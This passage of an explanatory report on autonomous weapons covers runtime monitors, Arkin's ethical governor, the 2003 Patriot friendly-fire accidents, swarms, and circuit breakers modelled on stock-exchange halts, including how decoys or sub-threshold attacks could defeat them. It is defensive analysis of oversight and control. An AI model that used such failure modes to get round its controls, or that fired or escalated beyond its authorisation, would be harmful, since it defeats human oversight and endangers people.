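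The tests now use real sensors, but intercepting a trainer jet over a home range is still far from fighting an enemy who jams and deceives. Test flights can be tightly controlled. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), which covers earlier plans for testing a monitored neural network, assumed good weather, a restricted range of manoeuvres and scenarios planned and simulated beforehand.

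### What a monitor cannot check

A monitor can check only quantities that a sensor can measure and an engineer can set a threshold for, such as position, speed, time since launch and rate of fire. It can't check whether a target is lawful or an act is hostile, because neither can be measured this way. When the patrol boat in the earlier example swerves around a floating net, a monitor on the other boat can measure the turn to within a degree, but that measurement doesn't show why the boat turned.

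A second image-recognition program could check the first, but engineers would then have two programs that are hard to verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the method to perception by having a learned system and a safety system work together, which could help a machine detect an obstacle it might otherwise overlook. But a soldier's size and position do not change at the moment he surrenders, even though attacking him becomes unlawful.

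### Arkin's ethical governor

In work for the US Army in the late 2000s, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. The governor blocks the attack by default. It first checks the proposal against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, then looks for a reason in the current orders to attack this target. If the proposal passes both checks, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and searches for a weapon and an aim point that would keep the harm in proportion to the military gain. If it finds none, the attack stays blocked.

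In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because the rules protected the site. This worked because the software had data identifying the people as fighters and the place as a cemetery. Critics such as the British roboticist Noel Sharkey object that such facts are hard to obtain. He argues that sensors cannot reliably distinguish a fighter from a frightened civilian, and that nobody has a formula for weighing civilian lives against a military advantage.

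Suppose a machine encounters 100 fighters and 900 civilians. Its software correctly labels 95% of the fighters and mistakes 2% of the civilians for fighters. It then labels 95 fighters and 18 civilians as targets, so about one target in six is a civilian. A governor that perfectly follows the rule "attack only fighters" would still allow attacks on all 18 civilians, because it relies on the software's labels.

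Arkin replies that autonomous weapons should be judged against human soldiers. People kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge, and a machine that does not need to protect itself can wait for better evidence before it shoots. He wanted such machines only for narrow tasks alongside soldiers, and supported a moratorium until they could do better than people. His comparison is a fair answer to critics who demand perfection, but it requires measuring how often soldiers and machines attack the wrong people in comparable situations. Armed forces have no such figures for future fights.

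Better sensors would not resolve the objection about responsibility either. Zampaglione and colleagues argue that holding a weapon responsible makes no sense, so a machine that decides to kill removes the accountability that deters people from unlawful acts. Arkin's design partly addresses this by telling the operator who is responsible and recording any decision to override the governor. It is less clear who should answer for an attack that the governor wrongly allowed.

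The governor is most convincing where its facts come from a reliable map, as with hospitals, cemeteries and no-fire zones. There it works much like any other monitor. Because it can only block attacks, adding it to a weapon should not cause new ones. It would do less to stop the two patrol boats from escalating. After A's mistaken warning burst, the rules of engagement may well permit each boat to fire back, so the exchange could grow even if both governors applied their rules correctly. A simple cap on shots would limit it.

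## How do machines of one force endanger each other, and what prevents it?

A weapon can stay within all its limits and still attack friendly forces. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and the pilot of another friendly aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. These three accidents are unusually good evidence of how automated weapons endanger their own side because official investigators examined each one.

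A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and normally reports to a battalion headquarters. It can run in a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft do not fly that high, but many were flying over Iraq when Patriot was used there.

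### The British Tornado

On 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

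The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send only the encrypted query, called Mode 4, because nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry lists the missing codes as a contributory factor, but loading them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

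The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet when its flight path changed.

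American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry lists eight contributory factors, including crew training and a return route that didn't account for the Patriots' positions. The British account is more useful for preventing accidents, because some transponders will always fail and correcting several of the other factors could have prevented the deaths despite that failure.

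### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the battery's radar but injured nobody, according to the Central Command spokesman in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* says the battery was preparing to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee that reviewed all three accidents for the Pentagon, says only that the Americans in the air mistook the battery for an enemy one, so it is unclear how close the battery came to firing.

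This accident most resembles an exchange between opposing machines, because the radar's action provoked the attack on it. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. A ban on firing at apparent anti-radiation missiles would have saved the Tornado, but it would also have prevented this battery from shooting at a real one.

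### The Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before a battery fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but ordered the launchers put on standby, so that no battery could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Hawley describes how this arrangement failed on 2 April. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of its flight and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

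The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a sequence from Central Command's summary that differs from Hawley's. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile. Each report made the operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. This may be the same order that Hawley describes as an order to make the launchers ready, since he calls it "tantamount to an order to engage". A clearer display of the firing mode could have prevented the accident as Hawley describes it, but the accident in Central Command's summary called for a better check on whether the track was a missile.

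*Machine Failing* attributes the false track to Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft. A radar calculates distance from the time its pulse takes to return. If it picks up a neighbour's pulse instead, it measures the wrong time and shows the target in the wrong place. An error of ten microseconds moves the target by 1.5 km. If the error grows by seven microseconds every second, the false target appears to move at about a kilometre a second, which is plausible for a short-range ballistic missile. Postol proposed a similar mechanism from outside the investigation in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. The Defense Science Board warns that the data are often insufficient to establish exact causes.

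### What the Army changed, and what it did not

The Army added checks to the chain of decisions before a launch, and instructors began training crews on similar incidents and teaching them to question the computer's classification, which they had learned to trust. Twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded the crews' skill at tracking aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). But Hawley writes that the Army did not lengthen the training substantially, and that similar incidents still happened in tests of new Patriot software.

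The Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on what it is measured against. Two of its 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft, but the coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so the losses amount to about one in 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimates that some 60 Patriot fire units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault could be expected to kill somebody.

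Evidence from the latest war is less useful. Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service lists them as friendly-fire losses. Neither source explains the mistake. *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (Antena 3, 2026) relays press reports that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired all three missiles. If those reports are correct, the accident is weak evidence about autonomous weapons.

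### Drone boats that collided

Machines can also endanger their own side without firing. Reuters reported in August 2025 that two US Navy drone boats had collided during a test off California. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, the other ran into its side and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier.

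The collision could happen without either boat misidentifying the other as an enemy. If a boat's course depends on its neighbour continuing to move, the boat needs to detect when the neighbour stops. It would have to do this with its own radar or cameras, because the fault that stops the neighbour may also disable its radio.

### Identifying friends

Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems can confirm that a platform is friendly but not that it is hostile. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, describes Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, as a secure way to identify friendly platforms that carry a transponder. An aircraft that does not answer may be hostile, civilian or friendly with a broken transponder, and a cheap drone may not carry one.

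The Defense Science Board puts the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles in 2003 at about 4,000 to one. If one friendly transponder in 200 fails to answer, there are 20 silent friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, and a battery that fired at everything silent would be wrong 20 times out of 21. Speed and height help to distinguish aircraft from missiles, but the Tornado's speed and height also matched the computer's criteria for a missile. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

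The people sending the query need a warning just as much when their equipment fails. On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two returning Navy jets for cruise missiles, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. The ship shot down one jet, whose crew ejected, and the missile it fired at the other passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know their IFF was down. The ship's data link had also failed repeatedly. People decided to fire, and investigators held the captain responsible because other available information indicated that the jets were friendly. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, emphasises a long pattern of rushed training as well as failed equipment.

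### Standing orders and reserved airspace

The three weapons control statuses work as follows:

| Status | Identified as hostile | Unidentified | Identified as friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Fire | Fire | Do not fire |
| Tight | Fire | Do not fire | Do not fire |
| Hold | Do not fire without an order | Do not fire | Do not fire |

The order "tight" protects an unidentified aircraft, but not one that a computer has labelled hostile. Units can normally still defend themselves under all three orders. "Tight" would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming straight at them.

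A change of status also has to reach every unit. If a message has a 95% chance of reaching each of ten batteries, the chance that all ten receive it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A commander who wants to protect returning aircraft can make "free" expire at a set time, so any battery that misses the message returns to "tight" automatically.

Reserved airspace can work without a transponder or a radio link. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, in which air defences would not fire on aircraft. The Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but the planners had not accounted for the Patriots' positions and the likely arcs of their missiles. An army could also separate drones by height, keeping its interceptors below 1,000 metres and its reconnaissance drones above 1,500. The gap allows for errors in measuring height, but an enemy drone at 1,200 metres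 would be out of the interceptors' reach. Enemies can also learn where a corridor is and fly through it, so planners have to keep moving it.

### Assigning targets

Under the nearest-target rule, ten interceptors may all target the same drone and leave the other nine alone. If each interceptor hits 70% of the time and a controller assigns one to each of the ten drones, an average of three drones get through. If each interceptor picks a drone at random, an average of 4.8 get through. Random choice is still much better than the nearest-target rule, and it works when the radios fail.

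The controller also has to consider the interceptors together. Suppose interceptor A is 2 km from drone 1 and 3 km from drone 2, while interceptor B is 3 km from drone 1 and 7 km from drone 2. If A takes drone 1, its nearest target, B has to cover the 7 km to drone 2, which takes 140 seconds at a closing speed of 50 metres a second. If A takes drone 2 and B takes drone 1, both reach their targets in 60 seconds.

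Any such plan depends on a correct list of targets. If two radars report one drone as two, the controller sends two interceptors after it, and if they merge two drones into one, the second gets through. Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* argues that batteries that cannot share precise tracks end up attacking the same threat. The article is a commentary on the 2026 war and gives no count of how often this happened, but the mechanism is plausible.

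### Who may fire when the link is lost

The British inquiry says the battery that hit the Tornado was operating autonomously. Here, "autonomously" means that the crew was making decisions without a full connection to headquarters, whatever mode the computer was in. An armed force has to decide in advance how much authority a crew or an uncrewed machine keeps when it lacks that full connection.

After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force, which controlled when Patriots could fire, barred them from firing even in self-defence unless it specifically approved the engagement. Hawley says this effectively took the Patriots out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Before the restriction, the Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none had caused damage. No more came afterwards, so the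 restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

A less drastic rule could pass authority to the nearest unit that still has a good link. The battery that relayed radio messages for the crew that shot down the Tornado had voice and data links to headquarters, so it might have decided for both. That would have taken part of the minute available. A crew that fears an anti-radiation missile could also switch off its radar, which removes the signal the missile follows. The missile might still hit the radar's last known position, and nearby troops would lose their protection while the radar was off.

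An uncrewed machine has nobody on board to take over the authority, so its fail-safe state determines what it does unless a commander has authorised particular attacks beforehand.

### Errors that spread through a network

Two independent sensors that each err 1% of the time will both be wrong at the same time about 0.01% of the time. If both rely on the same track, they will both be wrong 1% of the time. Even if only half of each sensor's errors have a shared cause, both will be wrong about 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times the rate for independent sensors.

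When enemies are rare, it matters a great deal whether a second sensor is independent of the first. Suppose 4,000 friendly aircraft pass for every enemy missile, and a sensor recognises every missile but mistakes 1% of the aircraft for one. It produces 40 false alarms for each real missile. An independent second sensor of the same quality would reduce those to 0.4, so an alarm from both would be real about 71% of the time. If the second sensor only repeats the first one's track, the operator still sees two agreeing reports, but all 40 false alarms remain and an alarm is real about 2% of the time.

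If two Patriot radars together created the false missile in the F/A-18 accident, the second battery's agreement was very weak evidence that the missile was real. A network can reduce this problem by recording which sensor made each measurement and when. Operators could then see whether they had two measurements or two copies of one, but separate measurements can still share a cause when the radars interfere with each other.

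A network can also attach correct data to the wrong object. *Machine Failing* describes a reconstruction of the 1988 *Vincennes* shootdown in which the Aegis software gave the Iranian airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who then asked about the old number would have been told that the aircraft was descending. This would help explain their false report of a descent, but they may instead have misread the airliner's distance as its altitude. An alert whenever the software changed a track number would have been a simple precaution.

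Machines that share software face a different danger, because one fault can disable many of them at once. The Navy found that the IFF software problem on the *Gettysburg* affected other kinds of ship too, and it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults by the time it released its investigation. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 1% chance of a software fault on a mission. If the faults are independent, about one drone fails per mission. If one condition, such as a date or an unusual radar signal, triggers the same fault in all of them, the average is still one failure per mission, but all 100 drones fail together on about one mission in 100. Installing updates in stages, or keeping two different versions in service, limits the damage but requires more testing.

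An enemy may also take over one machine and use it to send false tracks. Encryption does not stop this if the captured machine still holds valid keys. The other machines could ignore a track until two machines have detected the target for themselves, but they would then miss more real targets. If three machines are nearby and each has a 60% chance of detecting a target in time, at least one detects it 94% of the time, but at least two do so only 65% of the time.

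### Swarms

In a swarm, each machine acts on what it senses and on what its neighbours transmit, and no machine holds the whole plan. The swarm can share out targets by auction. Each drone broadcasts how many seconds it needs to reach a target, its neighbours pass on the lowest figure, and the drone with that figure attacks. If the enemy shoots it down, the next drone takes over.

Jamming can split the swarm. Suppose ten drones have found three targets, and jamming divides them into two groups of five. Each group holds its own auction and sends a drone to each target, so six drones attack the three targets. A limit on total attacks can fail in the same way. If the commander allows four attacks and each group counts only its own, the swarm can make eight.

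The commander can prevent this by distributing the permissions before launch. If four of the ten drones each carry permission for one attack, the swarm cannot make more than four attacks, however it splits. But if the enemy shoots down five drones at random, the swarm loses two permissions on average.

A commander can also set limits on the area, the time and the types of target, and each drone can check these limits for itself. The commander cannot know which drone will attack which target, because that depends on which messages get through. Anyone who launches a swarm therefore has to be willing to accept every attack those limits allow, including combinations of attacks that nobody simulated.

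Drones can pass an order to stop from neighbour to neighbour. If each relay takes 0.2 seconds, the order crosses a chain of ten drones in about two seconds, but it cannot reach a group that jamming has cut off. Permission to attack that expires unless somebody renews it every 30 seconds would stop that group too, but an enemy could then end the attack by jamming. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 1.5 km in 30 seconds, so it could still carry out an attack that began shortly after the last renewal.

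## Could a circuit breaker halt a fight between machines?

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses or restricts activity once it crosses a preset threshold, such as ten shots in a minute. Because nobody has to send an order, it can still take effect when jamming has cut off a group of drones. The military proposals borrow the idea from stock exchanges, which have used it with mixed results.

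### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the American regulators of futures and shares, begins with one large sale. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The program kept its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company's earlier sale of this size had taken more than five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

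High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts at once, so they soon sold them again, often to each other. Their trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. In a 14-second span after 2:45 p.m., the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Buy orders waiting in the market fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

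At 2:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, which gave buyers time to come back. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The pause worked even though the fund's program, the original cause, went on selling until about 2:51.

CME Group, which owns the exchange, points out that the E-Mini stopped falling at the pause while the share market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. The comparison is useful because both markets were pricing the same companies. But CME had an interest in defending its own mechanism, and prices might have turned without the pause, which a single event cannot rule out. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

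The share market then had its own crisis. The sudden fall triggered pauses that many trading firms had built into their systems. While staff checked whether the prices were real, some firms cut back their trading and a significant number withdrew completely. For some sell orders, the only bids left were placeholders of a penny, and some buy orders went through at $100,000 a share. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

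One shared pause therefore steadied the futures market, but many separate pauses helped drive buyers out of the share market. An army that gave each air defence battery its own circuit breaker could have a similar problem to the share market's, because one burst of jamming might trip every breaker and shut down all the batteries at once.

### Today's thresholds

The American exchanges also had breakers for the whole market in 2010, but none tripped. According to the SEC, the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones share index. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) puts the drop at nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%.

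*Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the SEC's guide for investors, sets out the lower thresholds that the exchanges have used since 2013. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m. onwards. On 9 March 2020, the index reached the 7% threshold less than five minutes after trading began, as Morris (2020) reported that morning in *Wall Street circuit breakers*.

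A different limit applies to single shares, which can trade only within a band around their average price over the previous five minutes. With a band of 5%, a share that has averaged $100 cannot trade below $95 or above $105. Trading in that share halts only if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, and the halt lasts five minutes. The band blocks extreme trades, much as a cap on a gun's rate of fire blocks an extreme response to an attack.

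A breaker also protects only the hours and products it covers. The bands apply from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., but several exchanges plan to trade shares 23 hours a day from December 2026, according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026). CME Group's *Velocity Logic* explains that when one share-index future trips CME's current mechanism, the whole group of related futures pauses for a few seconds. A navy would likewise have to choose whether a breaker stops one boat or every boat nearby.

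### Knight Capital's missing switch

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million (SEC, 2013), or about $10 million for every minute the software ran.

Knight kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the fault, as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* describes. Knight had not linked its risk-monitoring tool to the software that sent the orders, so crossing a limit did not stop the orders. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened. Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight had not designed as alarms.

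WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that American rules already required brokers to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceeded preset credit and capital limits. A very crude check would have been enough in Knight's case, since its software sent about 19,000 orders for each one it was supposed to fill. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. A weapons network could likewise compare the attacks its machines have launched with those a commander has authorised.

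Knight's case is the closest financial precedent for a breaker that one armed force runs alone. The firm could have installed one without any other trader's agreement, and it would have been the main beneficiary. Such a breaker has to stop the activity automatically, because with only a warning on a screen, the delay depends on how quickly someone reacts.

### China's four-day experiment

At the start of 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A 5% move stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

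On Monday 4 January, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. After trading resumed, the index took only seven minutes to extend its loss to 7%. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors scrambling to sell before the second halt stopped them. On Thursday, the index reached the second threshold one minute after trading resumed, according to the German broadcaster DW. The market had traded for only 14 minutes that day, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016). The regulator suspended the breaker that evening and said it had amplified the market's swings.

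Economists call this the magnet effect. A price moves faster as it nears a limit because people hurry to trade before the limit stops them. China's two thresholds were two percentage points apart, so anybody who wanted to sell that day had to do it at once. The first two American thresholds are six points apart, and reaching the second does not end trading for the day.

Evidence for the magnet effect is mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites studies of Taiwanese shares that found it and a study of American bond futures that found the reverse. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) examined all ordinary Chinese shares from 2000 to 2011 and found that limits on single shares calmed prices. But a limit on one share leaves investors free to sell others, while the 2016 breaker shut the whole market. Chinese shares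 might have fallen that week without the breaker, so its contribution to the fall is uncertain.

A commander who knows that the software will lock the guns after the tenth shot has a reason to choose the most valuable remaining targets early, even though a weapon with a fixed reply rule would not itself hurry as it approached the limit. This is one argument for a breaker that lets a person approve further attacks.

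### What exchanges have that wars lack

CME could stop every trade in the E-Mini because every trade went through its computers. Two navies have no such institution between them.

Traders also see the same price, so nobody has to argue about whether the market has fallen 7%. Two navies would each count shots with their own sensors. Suppose navies A and B fire equally often and have agreed to pause after 20 shots in total, but A's sensors count five shots for every four that B fires. A stops after about 18 shots have been fired, while B continues until the total reaches 20. A's crew then has a couple of seconds to decide whether B is late or cheating.

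A trading halt binds everyone at the same moment, so it gives no trader an advantage over another. But in a fight, the side that pauses first takes the other side's fire. Either side could also keep some weapons outside the agreement, or remove the circuit breaker in a software update after inspectors leave.

A pause is also much riskier in combat than in trading. A trader who cannot sell for 15 minutes may get a worse price, but a ship that cannot shoot for that long may sink. Even in a five-second pause, a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 km. Nor can anyone undo a hit in the way that exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the Flash Crash that evening.

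A breaker modelled closely on an exchange's therefore cannot work between states at war. A hotline might help them compare counts, but not within seconds. The two plausible substitutes are a treaty that requires breakers in both sides' machines and a breaker that one side builds for itself.

### A treaty breaker

Kyle Brown, an American infantry commander, Julian Gould, a mathematician, and Jesse Hamilton, a lecturer in military ethics who used to trade bonds, argue for the treaty. In Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, published by a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, they accept that an exchange's breaker depends on central control and that combat has none. Their proposal works in four steps:

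1. States agree on an "escalation metric", which might combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use.
2. A treaty requires every military AI system, including software that advises commanders, to contain a breaker tied to this metric.
3. If the fighting escalates too rapidly, the breaker pauses or scales back offensive action by all these systems.
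4. Surveillance and reconnaissance continue, so that commanders can see what is happening while they decide.

The metric's suggested components are poorly suited to a flash war. When two patrol boats return each other's fire in the toy model, the number of shots grows rapidly, but the numbers of combatants, fronts and weapon types stay the same. The metric would rise later if governments sent reinforcements or struck bases, but people usually make those decisions and have more time for them. Brown and his co-authors offer their list only as examples, so negotiators could add the rate of fire. Someone would still have to calculate the metric from figures that both sides have strong reasons to hide.

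As a precedent, they cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the ban on those weapons. The comparison is encouraging about whether states can agree on limits, but less so about verifying compliance, because a software update could restore a capability removed from an autonomous weapon, whereas it could not restore a destroyed stock of nerve agent.

They also raise the objection that an aggressor could seize what it wants without tripping the breaker. They answer that the metric should cover subtler forms of aggression, that defenders should be able to respond in proportion, and that a short-term defeat is better than a wider war. The last point may be right for the world as a whole, but a state that expects to be defeated has little reason to sign.

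Their most practical suggestion is for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to simulate escalation and test circuit breakers against it, since any threshold set without such tests is a guess. This would not require a treaty.

Some existing ideas are narrower. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes warning systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites. It also notes that the Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI call for ways to deactivate a system. Neither measure needs an enemy's consent. But a force could use both and still get into a growing exchange of fire, because each attack might come from a machine that is working properly and aiming at a genuine military target.

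### A breaker for one side

A navy could fit its own patrol boats with a breaker, as Knight Capital could have done with its trading software. It would have to decide what the breaker counts, what happens when it trips, and who resets it. Each possible count has a different weakness:

| What the breaker counts | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements or shots per minute | A runaway exchange of fire | A large genuine raid looks the same |
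| Own losses | A fight that is going badly | It trips only after the damage |
| Doubtful identifications | Bad weather, sensor faults, some deception | Confident mistakes do not count |
| Attacks launched minus attacks authorised | Faulty software | It misses a fight within a broad advance authorisation |

A navy could combine these counts, for example by lowering the limit on shots whenever many identifications are doubtful. This would help in the earlier case where debris and reflections inflated each side's count of incoming fire. But each extra condition gives engineers more combinations to test.

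When the breaker trips, it could stop the boat from firing at all. This ends an exchange fastest but is the most dangerous option for the boat if the attack is real. A milder restriction allows only self-defence, so the boat can shoot down an incoming missile but cannot fire at the vessel that launched it. A third option requires a person to approve any shot. This keeps every kind of attack available, but it needs a working radio link and somebody with time to answer. The last two options work well together because the boat can defend itself automatically while a person decides about anything more.

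The right length for the pause depends on its purpose. Against an opponent that only returns fire, five seconds would be enough in the toy model, because the opponent stops within two cycles. But the mistake that started the exchange may happen again after the pause, for example if sun glint still looks like a rocket flame. The pause therefore has to last until a supervisor has arrived and understood the situation, which means more than 48 seconds if the breaker trips after 12 seconds and the supervisor arrives after a minute.

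The boat should not reset its own circuit breaker, since its sensors may have caused the problem. A supervisor on shore with other sensors is better placed to decide, as long as the radio works. Resetting the breaker needs as much care as tripping it. If Hawley is right, the Patriot accident of 2 April 2003 showed this, because an order to make the launchers ready released an automatic shot. A safer reset would first let the boat fire only with human approval, and would require a separate order for automatic fire.

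The navy also has to decide whether the boats share one count. Ten boats with a limit of ten shots each can fire 100 between them, which may amount to a battle. A shared limit of ten prevents that but depends on a network that an enemy will try to jam. The navy could instead divide the shots among the boats beforehand, like the attack permissions in a swarm, but a boat under heavy attack would then have very few.

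### Choosing the threshold

In the toy model's 1.2 exchange, which starts at one shot per two-second cycle, the total that one side has fired after n cycles is:

1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2ⁿ⁻¹ = (1.2ⁿ − 1) / 0.2

After six cycles the total is 9.9 shots, so a circuit breaker set to ten shots trips at about 12 seconds. A human who steps in after 60 seconds does so after about 1,400 shots. Stopping early is also much safer for the boat, which has to absorb about three more shots from the other side if it stops at 12 seconds, compared with more than 200 after a minute.

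A lower limit would trip sooner, but it would also stop the boat during ordinary fighting. Suppose the boat fires four shots on average when it defends itself against a normal raid, and the number varies at random around that average (a Poisson distribution). The results for four limits are:

| Limit on total shots | Time until a runaway exchange trips it | False trips in 1,000 ordinary raids |
|---|---|---|
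| 5 | 6 s | 371 |
| 7 | 8 s | 111 |
| 10 | 12 s | 8 |
| 15 | 14 s | Fewer than 1 |

Raising the limit from five to ten makes the breaker trip six seconds later and allows five more shots, but it cuts false trips by almost 98%. Going from ten to 15 adds only two more seconds, because the exchange is growing faster by then. So if ordinary raids are small, a navy can set a fairly high limit and still stop a runaway exchange long before a person could.

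This result does not hold for heavy raids. If a raid requires 12 shots on average, a ten-shot limit would trip in about three raids out of four. The boat would lose its freedom to fire just when it has the most targets. A commander could raise the limit before an expected raid, but two machines may also be most likely to misread each other during intense fighting.

A total also does not show whether an exchange is growing. Two boats that steadily trade one shot per cycle still reach ten shots after about 18 seconds. The breaker could instead compare the number of shots in the last ten seconds with the number in the ten seconds before. In the 1.2 exchange, that number rises from about seven in the first ten seconds to about 18 in the next ten, a clear sign of growth. But this comparison takes 20 seconds, by which time the boat has fired 26 shots instead of ten. When there are few shots, the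 number can also jump from two to five by chance.

The Flash Crash also shows that an automated system can rely on a misleading measure. The fund's program used trading volume to set its pace, as if heavy trading meant that many buyers were waiting, but much of that afternoon's volume came from computers passing the same contracts back and forth. A count of shots could be similarly misleading if most of them were aimed at decoys.

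### Tripping the breaker on purpose

An enemy who knows the limit can exploit it by sending ten cheap decoys to draw ten shots and trip the breaker, then attacking while the boat is holding fire. If the decoys cost $1,000 each, the pause costs the enemy $10,000. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 2.4 km in 48 seconds, so it may reach the boat before the pause ends.

Keeping the limit secret helps only a little. If the navy picks a random limit between eight and 15 for each patrol, an enemy that sends 15 decoys trips the breaker every time, provided the boat shoots at all of them. An enemy can also stay below the limit. If the limit is ten shots a minute, an attack that draws nine shots a minute never trips the breaker, even if it lasts an hour and draws 540.

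The best reply to deliberate tripping is that the breaker should restrict only attack, not self-defence. Decoys would then stop the boat from striking the enemy's ships, but it could still shoot down whatever came at it. This also fits the toy model, because shooting down a missile gives the other side's software no incoming fire to answer. The exchange can therefore end while both sides remain protected.

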